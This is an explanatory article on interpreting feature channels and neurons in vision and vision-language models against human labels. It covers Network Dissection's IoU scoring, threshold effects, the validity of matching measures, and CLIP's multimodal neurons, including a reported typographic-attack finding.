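# Interpreting the feature channels of vision-language models against labels

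## What a channel is and what labels can show about it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and usually answers in text, such as a caption or a reply to a question about a photograph. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers); a language model, which produces the words; and a connecting mechanism, which lets the language model use the vectors. There are dozens of layers between the pixels and the words, and each layer computes hundreds or thousands of numbers for every part of the image. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, without anyone assigning meanings to these numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers represent.

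Researchers often study a channel by plotting its value at every position of the image as a map and checking whether the values are high where human annotators marked a dog, a wheel or the colour red. This comparison is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because a good match can arise in more than one way, and because a network can compute something without ever using it.

### One image through two networks

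A convolutional network, the older design, processes a photograph with filters, which are small blocks of weights. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced networks whose first filters measure 7 by 7 pixels. Given a photograph of a red bus, 224 pixels on each side, such a network slides each of these filters over it two pixels at a time. At each step, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid of 112 by 112 positions. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 grids.

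Each grid is a channel, one coordinate of a layer's output, with a value at every image position. The older name is "feature map", and *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) points out that these maps record both the strength of a response and its location. Later layers apply their filters to the channels below them instead of to pixels. In the 50-layer version of the network, the grids shrink and the number of channels grows until the bus photograph has become 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 numbers. Neighbouring numbers in a map correspond to positions 32 pixels apart in the photograph. The network averages each map into one number and computes its scores for 1,000 categories from these averages.

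A vision transformer has no sliding filters after the first step. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, giving N = HW/P² patches, and multiplied each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector called a token. In their "Large" model, every token has 1,024 numbers in all 24 layers. Placing the value of one coordinate, such as the 300th, at each patch's position again gives a map over the image. So a transformer has channels too, though their grids do not shrink from layer to layer. The model also has a classification token, which belongs to no patch, and computes its final answer from that token alone.

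To build a model that can talk about the bus, engineers attach a language model to the image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 is an early open example that researchers still use. Its encoder turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each token into the format the language model uses for words. The first LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this. The image tokens go before the text tokens, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, and the language model processes the whole sequence. The language model has 32 layers in the version that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) still calls this chain of encoder, connector (here, the projector) and language model the prevalent design.

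The grid can get coarser before it reaches the language model. Gemma 3, a newer model, starts from a larger image of 896 by 896 pixels, divided into 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 then averages these down to a 16 by 16 grid. A channel inside its language model therefore has only 256 positions on the image, fewer than in LLaVA-1.5, and a small object may not fill one of them.

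Each transformer layer has two parts, and the other two objects of study sit there. The feed-forward block handles every token separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a non-linear function. A neuron is one coordinate of the middle result, σ(W₁h + b₁). It is a channel that researchers read off right after the non-linear step. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, count 11,008 of them in each of LLaVA-1.5's 32 blocks, 352,256 in all. Text tokens pass through the same blocks as image tokens, so each neuron has a value at every patch of the bus photograph and at every word of the caption. (Many papers say "unit" for all of this. For Oikarinen,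 Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a unit can be any single number that a network computes from its input.)

The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head every token gets a query vector q and a key vector k, and the head computes

A = softmax(qkᵀ / √D),

where D is the length of those vectors and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. Row i holds the proportions in which token i draws on the others. When LLaVA answers "bus", one can take the row for the token at which it does so, keep the 576 weights that fall on the image, and fold them into a 24-by-24 picture. That is an attention map. On a screen it looks just like the map of a channel, and the two are easy to confuse. A channel's value at a patch is something the network has computed there. An attention weight is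 only the share that one token takes from the patch in one head, and it leaves open what the token takes. Another word or another head has another map.

### Labels in training and labels as a yardstick

Researchers usually compare these maps with auxiliary labels, which are annotations other than the target of the model's task. If a network learns to write captions, the captions are its target, and a list of the objects in each picture is an auxiliary label. A location label is an auxiliary label that also shows where the object or property is, using a pixel mask, a box or a set of grid cells.

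An engineer can use such a label as a training signal by training the model to minimise roughly task error plus λ times label error, where λ sets how much the label counts. If the label error measures how far channel 17 departs from the mask for "red", training will push channel 17 towards that mask.

The other use of labels leaves the network unchanged. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged five annotated image collections into one, Broden, with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They ran the images through trained networks and compared every convolutional channel with every label, using the labels only as a reference. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software assigned the colour labels, giving each pixel one of eleven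 common colour names. So even these reference labels did not all come from people, and Oikarinen and colleagues list studies in which a second model supplies all the labels.

A match between a channel and a label is less informative if the label was used to train the network than if it was used only to examine the network afterwards. If channel 17 was trained to follow red, a close match on new images confirms that the training worked, but it is no evidence that the network would have separated out red by itself. Matches also occur in networks that never received the label. Zhou and colleagues recall that channels for individual objects appeared in networks that had learned only to recognise places.

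The phrase "never received the label" is ambiguous, though. A model trained on captions has seen the word "red" thousands of times with images containing something red, but has never seen a mask showing where the red is. A study that calls its result unsupervised may mean that the model was trained without masks, or without either masks or words, which is a much stronger claim.

### Match, origin and use

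Three questions about a channel are easy to confuse: whether its activity matches the label, whether that match arose without the label being used in training, and whether the network's output depends on the channel.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a tiny network divides each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and has learned, from yes-or-no answers only, to report whether the picture contains a vehicle. Its last layer has two channels, one with high values on wheels and the other with high values on red things. The network computes its answer by summing the wheel channel over the grid and multiplying the red channel by zero.

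In the bus photograph ten of the 36 patches are red. The red channel is active on twelve, nine of them red and three belonging to an orange awning. (What counts as "active" depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.) Three measures describe the match:

- Precision is the share of the channel's active area that carries the label, here 9/12 or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the labelled area on which the channel is active, here 9/10 or 0.9.
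- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both share divided by the area that either covers, here 9/13 or about 0.69. It falls when the channel spills over and also when it misses something.

Oikarinen and colleagues define precision and recall the other way round from this report, because they treat the label as a prediction of the channel's activity rather than the channel as a detector of the label.

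If other pictures give similar figures, the channel matches "red". Training used no colour labels, so the match arose without them. To test whether the model uses the channel, a researcher ablates it by setting it to zero or to its average value, then measures how much the output changes. In this example, none of the answers change, so the model does not use the channel to produce them.

A channel that tracks redness can arise from random starting weights, because redness is close to a simple sum over pixel values. Training is unlikely to remove the channel if it does no harm. So even when a channel matches a label it wasn't trained to match, the match is weak evidence that the task required the concept.

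*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an equally simple numerical example. A network receives i, j and k and computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k, and k, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. The last hidden value is a copy of k and has no effect on the output, but the output still depends on k through the second hidden value. Likewise, a channel for "red" can have no effect on the output of a network that relies on red elsewhere.

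Trained networks behave this way too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the count from a single object token with over 90% accuracy, but copying such tokens from the run on one picture into the run on another did not change the predicted count. This is unavoidable at the output of the very last layer, because the model computes its answer from the classification token alone, but it is an empirical finding for the layers just before it. In the middle layers, copying an object token could change the answer even though the classifier read the count from it poorly. The experiment tested whole tokens rather than single channels, in one small model with artificial pictures, and it has no bearing on origin because the model was trained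 to count. It does show that match and use can differ, and that use can change from layer to layer.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between information that a network represents and information that it uses. Reviewing work on convolutional networks, they find that a channel's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for the task, although intervening on some readable channels did change the network's behavior. A high IoU therefore does not show whether the network uses a channel. They also caution that a small effect from ablation does not prove that a channel was unused, because later parts of the network can partly compensate for its removal.

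### Channels with several meanings

"Red" has been a fair name for the channel so far, but often no single word describes a channel well. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if interventions on it alter the model's behaviour for both. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses a looser definition, which requires only that a channel respond to several unrelated concepts. A comparison with labels can show at most that a channel is polysemantic in this looser sense.

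That paper names two possible causes. The first is that the network may have more concepts to store than channels. Broden alone has 1,197 labels, and a layer of the Large vision transformer has 1,024 channels. If strawberries and traffic lights hardly ever appear in the same picture, one channel can respond to both with little loss of information, provided that other channels distinguish kitchens from streets. The second is that a concept need not be stored in a single channel. A network can store "strawberry" as a particular mixture of forty channels, and each of the forty then responds a little to strawberries and to the other concepts whose mixtures include it.

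Older studies of convolutional networks suggest that neurons commonly respond to more than one concept. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) found this to some degree in most of the neurons it examined in one layer. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in a 50-layer network that responds to polka dots and metal textures, mostly in black and white. The paper therefore allows a neuron to have several labels.

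A one-word name leaves all this out, and the usual procedure tends to produce one-word names. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that a channel may detect several concepts, but they kept only the best-scoring label. The choice of pictures also matters. In a collection without streets, the channel for strawberries and traffic lights would appear to detect only strawberries.

A name can also be wrong when the channel has a single meaning that is missing from the word list. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on pets and test it on six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" gets an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. If the list didn't include "pet", the channel would be labeled "dog", and the label wouldn't show that the channel is also active on the cat.

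Some researchers therefore study mixtures of channels instead of single ones. They can find these mixtures with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features in a large set. Ablating a single channel is hard to interpret when the channel responds to more than one thing. Setting the strawberry channel to zero also removes its response to traffic lights, so a drop in the network's accuracy does not by itself show which of the two the network was using.

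## Scoring a channel against pixel annotations

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) computes the overlap score from the bus example for every channel of a convolutional network and every label in a large collection. Zhou and colleagues later extended the work to more networks and tested some of its settings. The method treats each channel as a tool for outlining one kind of thing in photographs and measures how good the outlines are. The networks in these studies are old, but researchers still use the scoring, for example on a model trained on a child's experience. The details of the scoring determine which channels get a name and how much that name tells us about the channel.

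### From activation map to name

The labels come from Broden, the merged collection of 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues joined synonyms, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. If a cat is black, a pixel marked "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Coverage is uneven. The average colour appears in 59,250 images, the average object in 491 and the average scene in 38.

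The scoring of one channel then goes as follows.

1. Run all the images through the network and collect the channel's values at every position of every map. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed. In the 50-layer network of the bus example, a map in the last layer has 49 positions, so 0.5% amounts to about one position in every four images. In most images such a channel counts as inactive everywhere.
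2. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which gives every pixel a weighted average of the nearest map values, with closer ones counting more. The pixels that reach the threshold form the channel's mask.
3. For each concept, add up over the images the pixels that lie in both the mask and the label, and divide by the pixels that lie in either.
4. Name the channel after the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector of that concept if the score is above 0.04.

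In symbols, if M is the mask of channel k in image x and L is the label for concept c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as c. Pictures from the texture collection have no object labels, so a picture without a "dog" label may still show a dog.

To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues counted each layer's "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one of its channels detects. Ten channels that all detect dogs add one to this count. The procedure needs no training and no access to the network's later layers.

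### A score worked out by hand

In this example, the label covers 12 cells of a 10 by 10 image and the channel's mask covers 8. In the drawing, L marks cells covered only by the label, C marks cells covered only by the mask, and B marks cells covered by both.

```
. . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .
. . L L L L . . . .
. . L L B B C . . .
. . L B B B C . . .
. . . . C . . . . .
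. . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . .
```

If a channel is active in 8 cells, the annotation covers 12, and they share 5, then together they cover 8 + 12 − 5 = 15 cells and IoU is 5/15, or 0.33. Precision is 5/8, or 0.63, and recall is 5/12, or 0.42. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, 10/20, or 0.5.

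F1 contains the same information as IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), so the IoU of 0.33 here gives an F1 of 0.67/1.33 = 0.5. The two scores rise together, so they always rank the candidate names for a channel in the same order. An F1 of 0.5 sounds better than an IoU of 0.33, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which score each one reports.

The method adds up pixels over the whole collection before dividing, so labelled images in which the channel is inactive lower its score. If a second image has 20 labelled cells and no activity, the score for the two images together is 5/35, or 0.14. Low scores are therefore common even for channels whose outlines look convincing in the few images where they are active.

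### What scores the threshold allows

An IoU of 0.04 sounds like almost no match. How little it is depends on how much of the collection the concept covers.

Let p be the share of positions in the channel's mask, here 0.005, and q the share that carries the label. If the channel has nothing to do with the concept, the two coincide on a share pq of the positions, and the expected score is roughly

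pq / (p + q − pq).

This grows with q but never exceeds p, so an unrelated channel scores at most about 0.005 for any concept. The cut-off of 0.04 is eight times that.

The threshold also limits how high a channel can score. The score is highest when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger, and it then equals the smaller share divided by the larger. If a channel keeps 0.5% of positions and a concept covers 10%, the limit is 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, so even a channel that is active only on this concept scores just above the cut-off. No channel can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of positions or less than 0.02%. The table gives the figures for a channel that keeps exactly 0.5%.

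| Share of positions with the label | Score of an unrelated channel | Highest possible score | Precision of a channel that scores 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.0049 | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 |

The last column shows that the same cut-off can mean very different accuracy, depending on how common the concept is. A channel at the cut-off is correct 80% of the time for a concept that covers 10% of all positions, but less than 10% of the time for one that covers 0.5%, which is still far better than chance.

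These figures assume that the channel keeps a 0.5% share in the images that count for the concept. The threshold fixes that share only over the whole collection, so a channel that is mostly active on texture photographs will keep more than 0.5% there and less elsewhere. This changes the channel's limits.

The choice of 0.5% also affects which name a channel gets. Zhou and colleagues varied the share between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser thresholds gave more channels the names of colours and textures. With a loose threshold, for example, the best match for both a painting channel and a horse channel was the colour brown. Zhou and colleagues reasonably prefer the tight threshold because it brings out what is distinctive about each channel, but "brown" correctly describes the same channels over more of their range. Another reason not to loosen the threshold while keeping the same cut-off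 is that, at 4%, an unrelated channel can score up to nearly 0.04 on a very common concept.

### What the channels matched

Bau and colleagues applied the procedure to several convolutional networks, some trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, and others on Places, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed a fifth network, DenseNet, between ResNet and VGG. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because detecting objects such as stoves and sinks helps a network recognise a kitchen. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers, and object and part detectors became more common in the last convolutional layer.

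The number of concepts with a detector rose with both depth and width. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 channels to 768, many more concepts had a detector, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 added little. Zhou and colleagues warn that this count may favour large networks, since a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept.

The training task also affected which detectors appeared. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks built from the images themselves, such as putting shuffled pieces back in order, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues take this as evidence that channels come to represent what the task requires. The colouring example is weak evidence, however, because a network that sees only grey images has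 no colour to detect.

In an experiment closer to vision-language models, Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network from scratch together with a language network that wrote captions, using photographs with five captions each. Many object detectors emerged in the residual network's last convolutional layer. Training used captions but no masks, so the result shows only that captions can be enough to produce channels that follow objects.

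A retraining experiment suggests some caution about channel names. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their names and 117 changed, including one that had detected white dogs and came to detect waterfalls. Among the changed channels, the old and new concepts were similar in shape in 47 cases, in texture in 31 and in colour in 18, and were similar types of object in only 13. The white-dog channel may have been responding all along to something white and uneven, which in ImageNet happened to be dogs.

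Human raters partly agreed with the automatic names. Bau and colleagues showed them the 15 images with the most active regions of a channel and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They used only channels for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements were due to vocabulary. For example, where a person had written "horizontal lines", the best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

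### Rotating the channels

A match between a channel and a concept would mean less if any random mixture of channels matched just as well. Bau and colleagues cite an earlier finding that single channels seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. They tested this by rotating the channel basis.

A rotation replaces every channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels, without losing information. Suppose there are only two channels, one for wheels with value w and one for red things with value r. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the new channels (w + r)/√2 and (r − w)/√2. We can recover w and r from these, but neither new channel outlines wheels or red things well on its own. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and with partial rotations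 it fell gradually as the rotation increased. If concepts were equally likely to lie in any direction, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

The rotated network can do everything the original can, because the next layer could undo the rotation. To test whether training also works on rotated channels, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from new random weights. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet, ten times for each, and the number of detectors dropped in both. So a network's accuracy does not depend on having channels that match words, and AlexNet's matches were a property of its particular channels.

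Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer a reason for this and show where it stops applying. The non-linear step in these networks is usually ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero and treats each channel separately. Reordering the channels or multiplying them by positive numbers has the same effect before the ReLU as after it, but a general rotation does not. ReLU therefore distinguishes the individual channels from other directions, and a network may learn to use that.

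If this is right, single channels should lose their advantage where no such step follows. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The share of interpretable channels fell with rotation in an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, as in 2017. It stayed the same in a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this final ReLU. Even before rotation, the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer channels that matched a concept.

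The same reasoning suggests that in vision-language models, a transformer's neurons are more likely to have individual meanings than the channels of a layer's output, because the neurons come right after a non-linear step and the output channels don't. The test supports this only by analogy, though, since none of these three networks was a transformer.

### Objections to the matches

The most detailed criticism comes from the philosopher of science Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He proposes that part of a model represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part removes or alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. He argues that Network Dissection gives weak evidence for the first condition and none for the second.

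The best channels shown in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and the paper gives no reason for the cut-off of 0.04. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the channels pass the cut-off, and those channels match only about a quarter of Broden's concepts. Up to 37 channels of one ResNet match "airplane", which does not suggest one channel per concept.

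The low scores are partly due to the threshold. If a channel's mask covers 0.5% of the positions and the concept covers 1.7%, the highest possible score is 0.30, so a channel with this score might never be active in the wrong place. If the concept covers only 0.5%, the highest possible score is 1, and 0.30 means that more than half of the active area lies outside the concept. Readers therefore need to know the concept's share of positions to interpret a published score. The objection is strongest near the cut-off for calling a channel a detector, where a channel for a small object can qualify even if over 90% of its active area lies elsewhere.

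Some concepts also go unmatched because they cover too few positions for any channel to score well on them. Suppose an object appears in ten images, fills a tenth of each, and belongs to a category with labels in 20,000 images. It then covers 0.005% of the positions, so a channel with a 0.5% mask can score at most 0.01 on it. It is unclear how many of Broden's unmatched concepts are in this group, and Freiesleben's point still applies to the others.

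Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. This supports the comparison between ResNet and AlexNet, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular channel detects airplanes.

Before Freiesleben wrote, Zhou and colleagues had listed several limits of their own method. It misses a channel for anything outside Broden's fixed vocabulary, such as the corner of a room. A channel for the legs of wooden stools would get a low score on "chair" and might not count as a detector. The method also misses groups of channels that represent a concept together, and enlarged maps can be a few pixels out of place. These limits make a low score poor evidence that a channel has no meaning, but they don't make a score just above the cut-off more convincing.

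Zhou and colleagues observed that detectors of the same category within a network can respond to different kinds of appearance. Several of the 37 airplane channels might therefore respond to different kinds of airplane image, for example one to airplanes on the ground and another to airplanes in the sky. That would be a sensible way to recognise airplanes, but "airplane" would then be too broad a name for each of these channels.

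The most serious gap is in the evidence about the channels' function. Researchers have since looked for this evidence by removing channels, and Freiesleben finds that the effects in the early experiments were mostly small.

### Testing the measures themselves

IoU is one of many ways to compare a channel with a label, and different measures can favor different names for the same channel. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures into a common form. Each computes a single score from two lists, one of the channel's activity on every input and one of whether the concept is present in each input. They then tested whether the score falls when they corrupt the labels.

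Besides IoU and F1, two common measures are the area under the curve (AUC) and Pearson correlation, both of which can use the channel's values without a threshold. AUC is the probability that the channel's value is higher at a randomly chosen labelled position than at a randomly chosen unlabelled one, so 0.5 is chance. Pearson correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the channel's values and the labels rise and fall together.

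In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues delete a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a channel active on all cats. In the extra-labels test, they randomly add positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a channel active only on dogs. A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score in both tests.

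The 10 by 10 grid shows how a measure can fail. If we remove half of the 12 labels at random, an average of 2.5 of the remaining 6 lie in the channel's mask, and IoU falls from 0.33 to about 0.22. Recall stays at 0.42 because the overlap and the labelled area shrink in proportion. If we instead add 12 labels at random among the other 88 cells, IoU falls to about 0.20, but precision rises from 0.63 to 0.68 because new labels sometimes land in the mask by chance. Precision cannot fall in this test, since extra labels cannot reduce the overlap.

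Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests in eight settings with vision and language models. These included neurons in hidden and final layers, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's activity), and concept bottleneck models, whose designers train certain neurons to stand for given concepts. The images came from ImageNet, Places and a collection of bird photographs, and the text came from web pages. They also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, for concepts present in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A measure passes if, in both tests, its score drops by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for over 90% of the neurons, real and simulated. The table shows the results on real neurons for some of the measures, with precision and recall as defined above.

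| Measure | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve pass as well. Two further measures gave unclear results, and the remaining eleven of the 18 fail. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the AUC in the table "inverse AUC". The version with the roles of channel and label exchanged fails the other test.)

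Most failures of these measures involve rare concepts. If a channel perfectly detects a concept present in one input out of 1,000, and half of the concept's labels are then removed, the channel is wrong on one input in 2,000 and accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. AUC also hardly changes, because the inputs that lost their labels are a small fraction of all unlabeled inputs. IoU ignores inputs where both the channel and the label are absent, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is. F1 falls to 0.67. Researchers most need measures that work on rare concepts, because most concepts occupy a small part of a photograph and sparse autoencoders produce features that are seldom active.

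The result for precision applies to the human ratings of 2017, because raters who see only a channel's most active patches are judging precision. They would accept "animal" for a dog channel, since every patch shows an animal and they can't see the cats and horses that the channel doesn't respond to. Oikarinen and colleagues found no human study whose measure passes both tests. One reason is cost, since such a study would need labels for thousands of images in which the concept is absent.

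Passing is a minimum requirement. To see which measures do best, Oikarinen and colleagues also tested them on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one category. They scored how reliably each measure ranked correct names above wrong ones, with guessing near 0 and a perfect ranking at 1. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and precision 0.67. Correlation probably does better because it needs no threshold, which would discard the difference between strong and weak activity and could not suit all neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in hidden layers may behave differently.

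Network Dissection's measure is one of the few that hold up in these tests, which is a point in favour of its 2017 names over those from studies that looked only at the most active images. But the tests only compare how well different names fit a channel. They do not establish how high a score must be to justify any name, so the cut-off of 0.04 remains arbitrary.

### What a report of a match should contain

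A channel's name should be chosen on one set of images and scored on another. Network Dissection tries 1,197 names on a channel and keeps the one with the highest score. That name wins partly because it happens to fit those images, so its score is likely to be lower on new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data for this reason, and test images from a different source are better still. They mention a study of the language model BERT in which neurons that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to respond to something quite different on another.

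A score also needs a chance baseline. The value of 0.005 derived above assumes that activity and labels are positioned independently, but photographers tend to centre objects, so a channel that favours the middle of the frame will overlap with many labels because of position alone. A researcher can measure this effect by repeatedly pairing the channel's mask from one image with the labels of another and rerunning the entire search for the best name each time. A rotated network, whose channels are random mixtures of the real ones, is a stricter baseline. In the AlexNet experiment, these mixtures still produced about a fifth as many unique detectors as the real channels did.

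The report should also state how many channels and concepts were tried. With 256 channels and 1,197 concepts, there are 306,432 pairs. If an unrelated pair passed the cut-off only once in 10,000 comparisons, about 29 of the 256 channels would still get a name by chance. Testing a single channel against one concept chosen in advance avoids this problem, so the same score is much stronger evidence. Readers also need the activation threshold and the share of positions that the concept covers, because these limit the highest possible IoU. An IoU of 0.05 may be close to that maximum or only a twentieth of it.

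## Neurons that respond to both images and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". A comparison with Broden's labels would miss much of what the paper reports, because those labels describe the contents of photographs. Later studies also use the term "multimodal neuron" for other things, such as a neuron that receives an image and makes certain words more likely, or one that is active on both the image patches and the caption, so evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others.

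### Photographs, drawings and written names in CLIP

The spider neuron belongs to CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the internet to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Goh and colleagues studied only the image encoder, which was a convolutional network in the version they used. "Responding to a word" therefore means responding to an image that shows the word.

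The researchers studied neurons in the last convolutional layer by collecting the images that activated each neuron most, producing feature visualisations, and turning English words into pictures to see which words activated each neuron. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% to be polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% to be uninterpretable. These are the researchers' own judgements, so the 76% is not comparable with the share of channels that pass an IoU cut-off.

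For a few neurons, they counted more carefully what kinds of images activated each one. They divided the neuron's range of activity into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. They sorted about 650 images this way for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that produced activity more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

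They point out that this count measures precision but not recall. Most images produce activity near zero, so any pictures of Trump that the neuron missed would go unnoticed among them. They therefore also tested the neuron on photographs, found by web search, of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone. Trump's photographs activated the neuron most, and those of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly.

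The counts also show why the top images can mislead. One neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its highest activity comes from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activity, which is much more common, the images mostly show people of African descent. A researcher who looked only at the top images would name this neuron after a country and overlook its response to ethnicity.

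Some concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's summary of the study, *multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complex form.

### Misleading CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds both to an object and to its name, writing the name on a picture might change how the model classifies the picture. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a short text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the altered photographs with a linear probe on CLIP's activity and counted a success when the target category ranked first only after the text was added.

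| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate. Without any added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The researchers had searched for texts that worked, so these rates are a poor guide to how well an arbitrary word would work. OpenAI reports that photographs of handwritten text often fool the model too, so the effect isn't limited to digital editing.

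They found the attack text "shark" by trying short category names, but they found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular writing. One neuron, for example, responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Reading the neurons therefore helped them predict mistakes that the whole model would make, which is better evidence for an interpretation than a convincing set of top images. Still, printed text changes the activity of many neurons at once. Showing that the piggy-bank neuron causes the mistake would require switching it off and checking whether the attack still works, which they did not report doing.

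### A language model that had never seen an image

CLIP was trained on images and text together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) looked for multimodal neurons in a model that joins BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text, to GPT-J, a language model trained on text alone. A single matrix converts BEIT's 196 patch vectors into the format that GPT-J uses for words. The matrix was trained on captioned images, while GPT-J stayed unchanged.

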